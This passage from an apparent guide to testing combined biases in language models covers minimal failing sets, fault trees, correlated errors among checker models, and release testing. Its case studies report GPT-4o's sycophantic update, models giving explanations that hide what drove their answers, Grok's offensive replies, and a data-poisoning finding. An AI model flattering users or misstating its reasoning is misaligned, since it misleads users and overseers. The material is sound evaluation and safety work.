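These guarantees fail if an opposing bias or a lucky answer lets a test pass, because the tester would then wrongly clear a faulty combination. With on/off factors, no array can guarantee to identify any two faulty pairs. Every test with A and B on also has C either on or off, so if "A on, C on" and "A on, C off" are both faulty, all of those tests fail whether or not "A on, B on" is faulty too. This is another reason to test each pair by itself when there are only a dozen or so biases.

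### When all three biases are needed, and when any two are enough

Suppose the same three biases are present in two questions, and each bias subtracts 1 from the model's margin. The first question is easier and starts with a margin of 2.5, while the second starts with 1.5.

| Biases present | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5, right | 1.5, right |
| Any one | 1.5, right | 0.5, right |
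| Any two | 0.5, right | −0.5, wrong |
| All three | −0.5, wrong | −1.5, wrong |

On the first question, the only minimal failing set is {A, B, C}. Removing any one bias from the full input corrects the answer, so three engineers who each investigated a different bias could report three different root causes, each with a successful repair as evidence. On the second question, the minimal failing sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. Removing any one bias leaves the answer wrong because the other two still cause the error, so the same engineers would report that they had found no cause.

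The two questions differ only in their starting margin, but that is enough to change the minimal failing set, so the tester shouldn't expect a set found on one question to be the same on the next.

Removing one factor and checking whether the result changes is what lawyers call the "but for" test: would the harm have occurred but for the defendant's act? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as the dominant explicit test in Anglo-American criminal law and torts. But courts still hold people liable in some cases where no single factor was necessary, such as when three factors were present and any two would have caused the harm, or when either of two acts would have been enough alone.

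Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, explains how a cause can be neither necessary nor sufficient for its effect. In his example, a short circuit causes a house fire. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Together, the short circuit and these conditions were sufficient, but the conditions would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. Mackie calls such a factor an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Each member of a minimal failing set has the same role.

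For something to count as a cause of a particular event, Mackie also requires that every sufficient condition present included it. All three biases meet this requirement on the first question. None does on the second, where A, for example, is part of {A, B}, but {B, C} is also present and is sufficient without A. Mackie recognizes this difficulty in a case where two bullets pass through a man's heart at once. Neither bullet meets his requirements, and he thinks our ordinary concept of a cause doesn't deal clearly with such cases.

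Under the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, a factor is a cause whenever it was a necessary element of some sufficient set that was present, so all three biases count as causes on both questions. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) formalizes this test and adds a requirement that a cause make a difference. The list of minimal failing sets contains the facts needed to apply any of these definitions, so a tester doesn't have to choose between them.

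Looking for a single root cause makes more sense when one bias belongs to every set, as A does in the expense claim. Mackie describes a similar case in cricket, where an injured wicketkeeper can't bat and a substitute drops a crucial catch. Either would have lost the match, but neither would have happened without the injury. Even so, A alone produces no error, and calling it the root cause leaves out what the other biases contribute.

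Any list of causes also depends on what the tester varies. Mackie uses the term *causal field* for the background against which people look for a cause, and a feature present throughout the field can't be the cause within it. If every test uses the same system prompt, no minimal failing set will include that prompt, even though the error may depend on it.

### What Shapley values and interaction indices add

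Some methods for explaining models divide responsibility for a result among its inputs. The most common method uses *Shapley values*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. To calculate them here, the tester scores a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0, then adds the biases one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. A bias's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders in which the biases can be added.

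Three biases can be added in six orders. If all three are needed, the error appears when the last one is added, and if any two suffice, it appears when the second one is added. Each bias comes last in two of the six orders and second in two, so its value is one third in both cases. The values correctly show that the biases contributed equally, but they don't show how many a fix must remove.

A *Shapley interaction index* measures how the effect of one bias depends on another. Let v be the score for the biases listed. With three biases, the index for A and B is the average of their interaction without C and with C:

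½[v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)] + ½[v(ABC) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(C)]

There is also an index for all three biases, which is how much the interaction between A and B changes when C is added.

| | All three needed | Any two suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal failing sets | {A, B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |
| Shapley value of each bias | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Index for each pair | 1/2 | 0 |
| Index for all three | 1 | −2 |

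The indices distinguish the two cases, but the zero doesn't mean that A and B have no joint effect. Without C, A and B are each harmless alone but cause the error together, so their interaction is 1. With C, either one causes the error and adding the other changes nothing, so their interaction is −1. The average is zero even though A and B form a minimal failing set.

Both measures also depend on the scale used for v. If v is the margin instead of the answer, every bias has a Shapley value of −1 on both questions and every interaction index is zero, because the biases' effects on the margin add. The nonzero indices in the table come entirely from the threshold between right and wrong answers. Calculating either measure exactly requires the results for all eight combinations, and a tester who has those results can read the minimal failing sets directly from them.

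### Errors that occur only some of the time

When a model's answers vary, whether a set of biases counts as failing depends on the error rate the tester will accept. Suppose the model errs on 2% of calls with no bias, 5% with any one, 20% with any two and 60% with all three. All three biases are needed to exceed a cutoff of 50%, but any two are enough to exceed 10%. The tester should choose the cutoff before seeing the results and report the error rates as well as the sets that fail.

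Chance is a particular problem for delta debugging because each result determines what the search discards. In the eight-sentence example, suppose the model errs on 60% of calls when sentences 1, 7 and 8 are all present and on 2% otherwise. With one call per input, all 17 results will match the table only about 16% of the time. If the tester makes ten calls per input and counts three or more errors as a failure, this rises to about 95%, but the search requires 170 calls. The tester should then check the final set with new calls, both as a whole and with each sentence removed in turn.

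### The model's explanation of its own error

The model's explanation of why it approved the expense claim is another output, so the biases in the conversation can influence it as they influenced the decision. The explanation may sound convincing, but it isn't based on a comparison of runs with and without each bias.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested such explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct option was always "(A)". The models then became more likely to choose "(A)" on new questions, and they often wrote plausible reasoning for the wrong answer without mentioning the pattern. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but the tester would still have to check whether the influences they mention affected the answer.

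A model's explanation can still suggest a bias that the tester had not considered. The tester should add it to the list of suspects and test it in combination with the others. Suppose any two of three biases are enough to cause the error, and only one of them appears in the explanation. Removing that bias won't correct the answer, because the other two remain, even though it belongs to two of the three minimal failing sets.

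## Estimating how often compound failures will occur in use

In a test with matched inputs, the tester deliberately puts two biases together, so the test measures the error rate when they coincide but not how often they coincide in real inputs. The risk in use depends on both. Suppose features A and B each trigger a bias, each occurs in 10% of inputs, and the model errs on 12% of the inputs that have both. If the features occur independently, 1% of inputs have both, and the model makes this kind of error on 0.12% of all inputs. If half the inputs with A also have B, 5% of inputs have both, and the error rate is 0.6%.

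### How often biases coincide

Features often share a cause. A bad scan both blurs a page and produces look-alike characters, and a user who is sure of the answer may state an opinion and mention only the facts that support it. Other features, such as high and low word overlap, cannot occur together. There seem to be no published measurements of how often bias-triggering features coincide in real use. The closest evidence is from benchmark data, in which few sentence pairs had more than two of Sun and colleagues' five features.

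Reliability engineers call the mix of inputs that a system receives its *operational profile*. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply this idea to language models. They divide inputs into groups, estimate the failure rate in each, and weight each rate by the group's share of use. For two biases, the natural groups are the four combinations of a two-by-two design. The table uses the error rates from the earlier example:

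| Features | Error rate | Share of inputs if independent | Errors | Share if half of A's inputs have B | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 81% | 1.62% | 85% | 1.70% |
| A only | 5% | 9% | 0.45% | 5% | 0.25% |
| B only | 6% | 9% | 0.54% | 5% | 0.30% |
| Both | 12% | 1% | 0.12% | 5% | 0.60% |
| Total | | 100% | 2.73% | 100% | 2.85% |

Errors on inputs with both features rise fivefold, but the total rises by only 0.12 percentage points, because the overlap leaves fewer inputs with just one feature. The rise equals the extra overlap (4% of inputs) times the interaction in error rates (3 percentage points). If the features' effects on the error rate were additive, the overlap would not affect the total. The overlap matters most when neither bias causes errors alone. If the model erred only when both features were present, the total would rise from 0.12% to 0.6%.

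To measure the overlap, the tester can take a random sample of logged inputs and record which features each one has. Rare combinations require a large sample. If 10 of 1,000 inputs have both features, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Even if the 12% error rate were exact, the risk could range from 0.06% to 0.22%. Counting each feature separately and multiplying the shares would take fewer inputs, but it assumes that the features occur independently, which the tester needs to check.

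Tunctürk and colleagues' system reads the official hazard statements for a chemical. They had no usage records, so they assumed that 80% of requests would concern chemicals with more than one statement. They point out that a real log would be hard to sort this way, because the number of statements is part of the correct answer. Bias features are easier to count because most of them are visible in the input.

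The estimate also depends on the 12% error rate holding for the inputs that people actually send. If users tend to state an opinion when a question is hard, inputs with a stated opinion will start with smaller margins than the test items did, and the model will get more of them wrong. The test should therefore include some real inputs in which the features occurred together naturally.

### Building a fault tree

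Many systems check a model's answer before anyone acts on it, so the risk also depends on which errors the check misses. A *fault tree* is a diagram that connects an unwanted outcome, called the top event, to the combinations of causes that can produce it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes how an analyst starts at the top event and works backwards. An event at an *AND gate* occurs only if all the events below it occur, while an event at an *OR gate* occurs if at least one of them does.

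This is a small tree for a wrong answer that gets past a check, with the features occurring independently:

- **A wrong answer reaches the user** (AND)
  - **The model gives a wrong answer** (OR)
    - **It errs on an input with both features** (AND)
      - Feature A is present: 10% of inputs
      - Feature B is present: 10% of inputs
      - The model errs when both are present: 12%
    - It errs on any other input: 2.61% of inputs
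  - **The check lets the error through** (OR)
    - The check does not run: 1% of errors
    - The check runs but accepts the wrong answer: 4% of errors

The handbook's minimal cut sets are the minimal failing sets of the previous section. This tree has four, because the model can err in two ways and the check can let either error through in two ways. The analyst calculates the probability of each set and adds the probabilities. Here the total is 0.14% of all inputs, and inputs with both features account for only 4% of that.

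Now suppose that half the inputs with A also have B, and that the same features influence the check. On inputs with both, the check accepts half of the wrong answers instead of 4%. The total rises to 0.42%, and inputs with both features account for 73% of it. The tree looks the same in both cases, but the first version assumed that A and B occur independently and that the check's mistakes are independent of the model's. A developer who relied on the first version would probably have worked on a different source of errors.

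The tester can test the second assumption directly by running the check on the wrong answers the model gave to joint inputs. The check's miss rate on ordinary errors should not be used instead, because those errors may be easier to spot.

### Why analysing one failure at a time misses combinations

*Failure modes and effects analysis*, or FMEA, works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. The analyst lists every component and each way it can fail, then records how likely each failure is and how it affects the whole system. In the NASA handbook's example, two amplifiers work in parallel, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. In 90% of failures the amplifier stops conducting, which is non-critical because the other amplifier keeps working. Another 5% are short circuits, which always bring the system down. The remaining 5% are other kinds of failure, which the analyst cautiously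 treats as critical. Adding up the critical entries gives a 1 in 5,000 chance of system failure.

That total leaves out the case where both amplifiers stop conducting. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that these analyses "do not consider combinations of component faults". The UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* guidance also says that analysts generally consider failures one at a time and may overlook important combinations. In an FMEA of a language model's biases, two biases that cause errors only together would each get a row marked harmless.

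For years NASA relied on FMEA and other non-numerical methods. According to the handbook, an early calculation of the chance of getting Apollo astronauts to the moon and back gave an unacceptably low result, which discouraged the agency from doing more such calculations. It recognized the importance of fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment only after the Challenger accident in 1986.

The handbook also describes an extension, the *double failure matrix*, which gives each pair of failures its own cell. Its example is a fuel system with two parallel lines, each with two valves. If one valve sticks closed, it does little harm because fuel can flow through the other line, but if a valve in each line sticks closed, the flow stops. Like a test of every pair of biases, the matrix leaves out failures that need three causes.

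### Common-cause failure and the beta-factor

A second check protects against the mistakes of the first only if the two miss different errors. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause makes several components fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks for this risk in groups of components that are similar in aspects such as purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Two language models might similarly share training data, a provider or a prompt, or receive the same misleading sentence in their input.

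The *beta-factor model* is a simple way to allow for this. It divides each component's failure rate into an independent part and a part due to events that make the whole group fail. The beta-factor is the fraction of the total rate due to those events. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the model to Fleming, describes it as the default in safety standards such as IEC 61508, and gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment. Values can be higher for components that share their environment, design or maintenance.

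Suppose three checks each miss 5% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error 0.0125% of the time (0.05³), or once in 8,000 errors. But if a tenth of each check's misses come from one shared cause, 0.5% of errors get past all three for that reason alone. The independent misses add only about 0.01%, so the total is about 0.51%, or one error in 200. Adding a fourth check with the same weakness would hardly change this total, but halving the shared misses would nearly halve it.

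In the amplifier example, the chance that both amplifiers stop conducting is less than one in a million if they fail independently. With a beta-factor of 10%, it is about 1 in 11,000, which is nearly half of the total from the FMEA.

Combining the results of several checks adds another part that can fail. Tunctürk and colleagues let three models vote on the hazard statements and calculated the failure rate as

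v + (1 − v) × F

where v is the probability that the voting step itself fails, and F is the probability that at least two models fail. More models can reduce F but not v. With a voting step that failed 0.1% of the time, the estimated failure rate was between 3.6% and 6.2%, compared with 8.2% to 12.6% for the second-best model alone. If the voting step failed 5% of the time, the voting system's range rose to between 8.3% and 10.8%, and most of the advantage disappeared. The best model alone had a range of 0.05% to 3.6%, so the vote did not clearly improve on it in either case.

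### How often different language models make the same errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects shared errors to correlation. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.5% of the time. This rate can be as high as 5% if the better model errs only where the other one does. For two checks with the same low error rate, the correlation between their errors (ρ) is nearly equal to the beta-factor, so a beta-factor of 10% means a correlation of about 0.1.

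Recent measurements for language models are mostly higher than that. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference answers. They also calculated how many independent judges would give an average as precise as the group's, which is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n judges. On the same 400 pairs of responses, they found:

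| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six and the five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the second row come from different companies, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. But a low correlation alone does not make a group safer. By Gorbett and colleagues' formula, two typical open-weight judges from the table would both be wrong about 16% of the time, while two from the second row would both be wrong about 5% of the time.

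Faulty reference answers could explain part of the high correlation, because accurate judges who all reject a faulty answer appear to err together. Suppose 3% of reference answers are wrong and each judge independently misjudges 5% of pairs. The measured correlation would be about 0.33, even though the judges' real mistakes are uncorrelated.

Other studies measured how often models that err choose the same wrong answer. A check that compares answers can miss these shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two of 71 models were both wrong on a four-option question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random wrong answers would match a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers controlled for shared providers. In *Do Large Language Models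 Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

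Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often a whole group fails. If three checks each miss half of all errors and every pair is independent, all three could miss the same error anywhere from 0% to 25% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, and all nine disagreed with the majority of human annotators on 51 of them. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the nine models were unanimous, their answer differed from the human majority's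 9.1% of the time.

Choosing a checker from a different model family, a common precaution, may help less than people expect. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read 15 open models' verdicts from their internal activations. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The two models' error rates affected this share about as much as the correlation between them did.

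Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester gives both models two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the rate of shared errors, but it misses every case in which both models accept only the false claim.

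These figures come from general benchmarks, so they can't provide a beta-factor for a particular pair of biases. A checker that reads the same misleading text as the model could share many more of its errors, while one that never sees that text might share few. The NRC notes that uncertainty in modelling common causes sometimes also leads analysts to overestimate the problem. In Tunctürk and colleagues' test, the two weaker models would have both failed in about three runs if their failures were independent, but they never failed in the same run. This is weak evidence of independence, because the failures came from only four of the nine chemicals.

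### Whether these methods suit language models

Engineers developed fault trees, FMEA and the beta-factor for equipment made of separate parts, each with a failure rate they can estimate from experience. A language model has no part whose breakdown corresponds to a bias. When two biases produce a wrong answer, the network still carries out its calculations correctly.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes a broader version of this criticism in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). She argues that software doesn't wear out or fail at random, and that many accidents now happen while every component works as designed. Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. During a restart, a protection system closed to keep liquid out of the exhaust gas system. This also trapped gas in the reactor, where an unexpected reaction was producing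 more of it, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. Analysts who looked only for broken components would have missed the danger, because the protection system had done what its designers intended.

Slides from AVIATE (2024) at the University of Illinois list the assumptions behind studying a system piece by piece. One is that components behave the same way alone as they do within the whole, but this is false when biases interact. Another is that examining interactions in pairs is enough, which fails for an error that needs three biases.

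The failure rates are also hard to estimate. Leveson argues in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that past data predict the future poorly because a system's use and environment almost always change, even when its design does not. The problem is worse if people can profit from an error. If employees discover that an expense claim usually passes when it contains both a suggested decision and a long justification, more of them will include both, and the earlier estimate of how often the two appear together will be too low.

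Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst identifies the losses to prevent, maps who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives, and looks for actions that could be unsafe. In the expense-claim example, the analyst might ask whether the checker needs to see the claimant's rank and the user's suggestion. Hiding both could remove a shared cause without requiring an estimate of its probability.

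Fault trees can still be useful for this purpose despite the criticism. Leveson accepts that component failures still cause accidents and presents the new approach as an extension of the old one. The events in a tree can also be something other than broken parts, such as the input features and measured error rates in the tree above. For compound failures, the main benefit of a fault tree is that it exposes assumptions of independence. Whenever an analyst multiplies two probabilities at an AND gate, a reader can ask why the second probability should stay the same when the first event occurs. A single figure for a system's overall accuracy doesn't show these assumptions.

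However, a tree can expose only the assumptions that its builder includes. In Tunctürk and colleagues' experiment, the vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single models. The remaining failure occurred when a server error removed one model's answer. The system then required the other two to agree on each hazard statement, so when one of them left a statement out, the system dropped it. This rule worked as designed, but the researchers' model of the system did not include it.

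The tree is therefore more useful for comparing risks than for stating one exact probability. The tester can calculate the result assuming the features are independent, then with the measured overlap, and then with the largest plausible overlap, and do the same for the errors that the model and the check share. If the conclusion changes between these cases, the tester knows which quantity to measure next. Each figure also needs a date and a model version, because a change to the model, the prompt or the check can make it obsolete.

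## Testing model updates and fixes in combination

A tester can treat changes to a model or product as factors, like biases in an input. Each change, such as a new reward in training, a new line in the system prompt or a memory setting, is off in the current version and on in the new one. If developers test every change separately and then release them together, users may be the first to try the combination.

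### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, to update a model, the company often tests many small training adjustments independently, combines them in one model and evaluates that model before launch. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have helped make the model more sycophantic.

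Reward signals score a model's responses during training so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two new training signals could each be harmless alone but cause an error together, even if they don't interact. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid response 3 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering response 2 points higher. With either new signal, the candid response still wins by 1 point. With both, it loses by 1 point, and training starts to favour flattery.

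OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and used intelligence and safety scores to narrow them to a handful. Users preferred one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Choosing a version this way can itself increase sycophancy, because the most flattering candidate has an advantage if users like flattery.

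The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

They also report a more specific diagnosis than OpenAI's. Teams that examined how HH was made concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. This points to one change, but neither account gives results for a version without that change or with only that change. So we can't tell whether the feedback signal was enough by itself, whether several small effects added up, or whether the changes interacted.

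The rollback doesn't answer this either, because it removed all the changes at once. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't go back further because that would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

### Three changes to Claude Code

By contrast, the three faults behind the complaints about Claude Code were mostly separate, as the dates given by Anthropic show:

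| Change | In effect in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to keep text short | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The instruction could not have interacted with the other two changes for anyone using an up-to-date version, because both had ended before it began. Those two changes overlapped for about two weeks and could have affected the same session, but Anthropic doesn't report an interaction between them.

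In Anthropic's own testing, however, an unrelated change to how the tool displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the deletion bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested versions built for the public. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug even harder to reproduce. Testers should record every experiment active in a session, because changes that hide a fault are as much a part of the test conditions as changes that cause one.

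OpenAI had investigated a similar decline in Codex, its own coding tool, the previous autumn. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports several small causes rather than one large one, including weaker results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages in under 0.25% of sessions. Performance also fell when a session repeatedly replaced its history with a summary, and this became more common over time. Users could therefore see a decline even if the summaries had not become worse.

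The Codex team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a product on or off, and planned to remove 80 more. Sixty flags have more than a billion billion combinations, so removing unnecessary flags is often the easiest way to make testing more complete.

### What removing a prompt line can show

Anthropic added the instruction to keep text short as a fix for Opus 4.7's tendency to write too much. It told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task required more. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality.

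When Anthropic investigated the complaints, its engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Removing a line in this way, called *ablation*, measures its effect while the rest of the prompt is present. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to keep the line, but it can't show whether the harm depends on the other lines.

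The table gives invented scores for two cases:

| Version of the prompt | Line is harmful alone | Line is harmful only with other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the line nor the other changes | 80% | 80% |
| Other changes only | 80% | 80% |
| The line only | 77% | 80% |
| Both | 77% | 77% |

Testing the full prompt with and without the line compares the last row with the second, which shows a 3-point drop in both cases. Only the third row distinguishes the two cases. Anthropic says the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but it doesn't publish results for the line without those changes.

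The size of the drop is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of evaluations or tasks. Reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 77% would take about 2,900 independent tasks per version, or fewer if both versions are tested on the same tasks. The drop appeared in two models, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

Removing one line at a time can also miss lines that have the same effect, just as it can miss biases that are each sufficient to cause the error. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a user's report that other instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic withdrew this one. If such lines were present during the ablations, the 3% drop may understate the combined effect of all these lines.

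xAI used ablations in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok gave offensive responses on X. A statement quoted by Willison (2025) blames three lines that told Grok not to fear offending people, to match the tone of a post and to reply like a human. It doesn't say whether each line did harm alone or whether the harm required several. The line about tone probably also depended on the input, since matching a friendly post is harmless and matching a hateful one is not.

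### A procedure for releases

Testing a release in combination takes five steps:

1. List every change since the last version, including changes to training data, rewards, prompts, tools and default settings. Make each one possible to switch off.
2. Test the current version, the combined version and each change alone on the same items.
3. Remove each change from the combined version and test again.
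4. If a change has a different effect alone than it has in the combined version, test it in pairs with the other suspected changes.
5. Save the inputs and combinations that failed, and run them again before later releases.

For k changes, the second and third steps require 2k + 2 versions. With five changes, that is 12 of the 32 possible combinations. In an invented example of a five-change release, 4% of the current version's answers are sycophantic, compared with 15% of the combined version's.

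| Change | Rate with only this change | Effect alone | Rate with all changes but this one | Effect in the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | +2 points | 5% | +10 points |
| B | 5% | +1 point | 6% | +9 points |
| C, D and E (each) | 4% | 0 | 15% | 0 |

If the effects added, each change would have the same effect in both comparisons. A and B each have an effect 8 points larger in the release, which suggests that they interact. In general, the difference between A's effects in the two comparisons is the sum of all the interactions that involve A. That difference can therefore be zero when a positive interaction and a negative one cancel.

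The tester should next run A and B together without C, D or E. If the rate is 15%, A and B are enough to cause the problem. If it is lower, they also need at least one of the other changes. This can be true even though removing C, D or E alone had no effect, because any one of the three might complete the combination.

Prompts and settings are easy to switch, but each version of a training change may require its own training run. When a team can't do all the runs, it makes sense to start with changes that could affect the same behaviour, such as a new reward based on user ratings and a new weighting of the existing rewards. Separate checks of the training data are not enough, because clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*.

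Tests should also cover situations that a change was not meant to affect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for this style tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the others.

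OpenAI then compared responses with and without the Nerdy prompt during training. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, even though only the Nerdy responses had received the reward. Training and the prompt therefore interacted strongly when measured by the number of mentions, but hardly at all when measured by ratios. A test limited to the Nerdy personality would have missed the rise in responses without the prompt.

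OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. When staff saw the same habit in that model, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress it. Such a patch becomes another factor in every later release. It may be unnecessary if a new model doesn't have the problem, so a team should test removing old patches as well as adding new ones.

Each saved failure needs a record of the correct answer, the model version and every setting that was on. A fix that passes only the saved cases may be too narrow, so the team also needs new items with the same combination.

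The companies' reforms cover parts of this procedure. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the Claude Code prompt and continues to test the effect of each line. It also said that more of its staff would use the exact public version and that it would gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence. OpenAI added sycophancy tests and said it would block launches over behavioural problems even when user tests looked good. However, neither company's account commits it to testing suspected changes in pairs. A gradual release limits how many people a bad combination affects, but it doesn't identify the cause unless different users receive different combinations.

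### Why fixing one bias can expose another

A bias that favours the correct answer can cancel out a bias that favours the wrong answer. Removing the first bias then causes an error, even if the second is no stronger than before. Sun and colleagues' results on opposing biases hinted at this cancellation, but the best evidence comes from image classifiers.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, trained models to distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training images. An added object, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car, also matched in 95%. The models could therefore use either the background or the object as a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the answer in training but not always elsewhere.

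A model trained in the ordinary way was 97.6% accurate on images with the same mix as the training data. Accuracy fell from that level by 15.3 percentage points when only the background was misleading, 11.2 when only the object was, and 69.2 when both were. These figures imply an error rate of about 0.8% when neither was misleading. Adding the separate increases in error rate predicts 30.5% errors when both are misleading, but the actual rate was 71.6%. Adding the effects in log-odds predicts about 80%. The combined effect was therefore much larger than the sum of the separate effects when measured in error rate, and slightly smaller when measured in log-odds.

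Li and colleagues then tried four methods that use labels to reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. When the methods had labels for only one shortcut, the accuracy drop for the other shortcut grew in all eight comparisons, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. In the worst case, a method that resampled the training images eliminated the drop for misleading objects but increased the drop for misleading backgrounds from 15.4 to 60.2 points. With labels for both shortcuts, the methods reduced both drops, though the resampling method's accuracy on ordinary images fell to 71.1%.

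Li and colleagues interpreted the larger drops as greater reliance on the remaining shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows mathematically that a drop can also grow when that reliance stays the same. In Alavi's simplified model, the margin is the strength of the real evidence, plus the strength of every shortcut that favours the right answer, minus the strength of every shortcut that favours the wrong one. The table shows what happens if the car itself contributes 1 and each shortcut contributes 2:

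| Background favours | Object favours | Margin before the fix | Margin after removing reliance on background |
|---|---|---|---|
| right answer | right answer | 5, right | 3, right |
| wrong answer | right answer | 1, right | 3, right |
| right answer | wrong answer | 1, right | −1, wrong |
| wrong answer | wrong answer | −3, wrong | −1, wrong |

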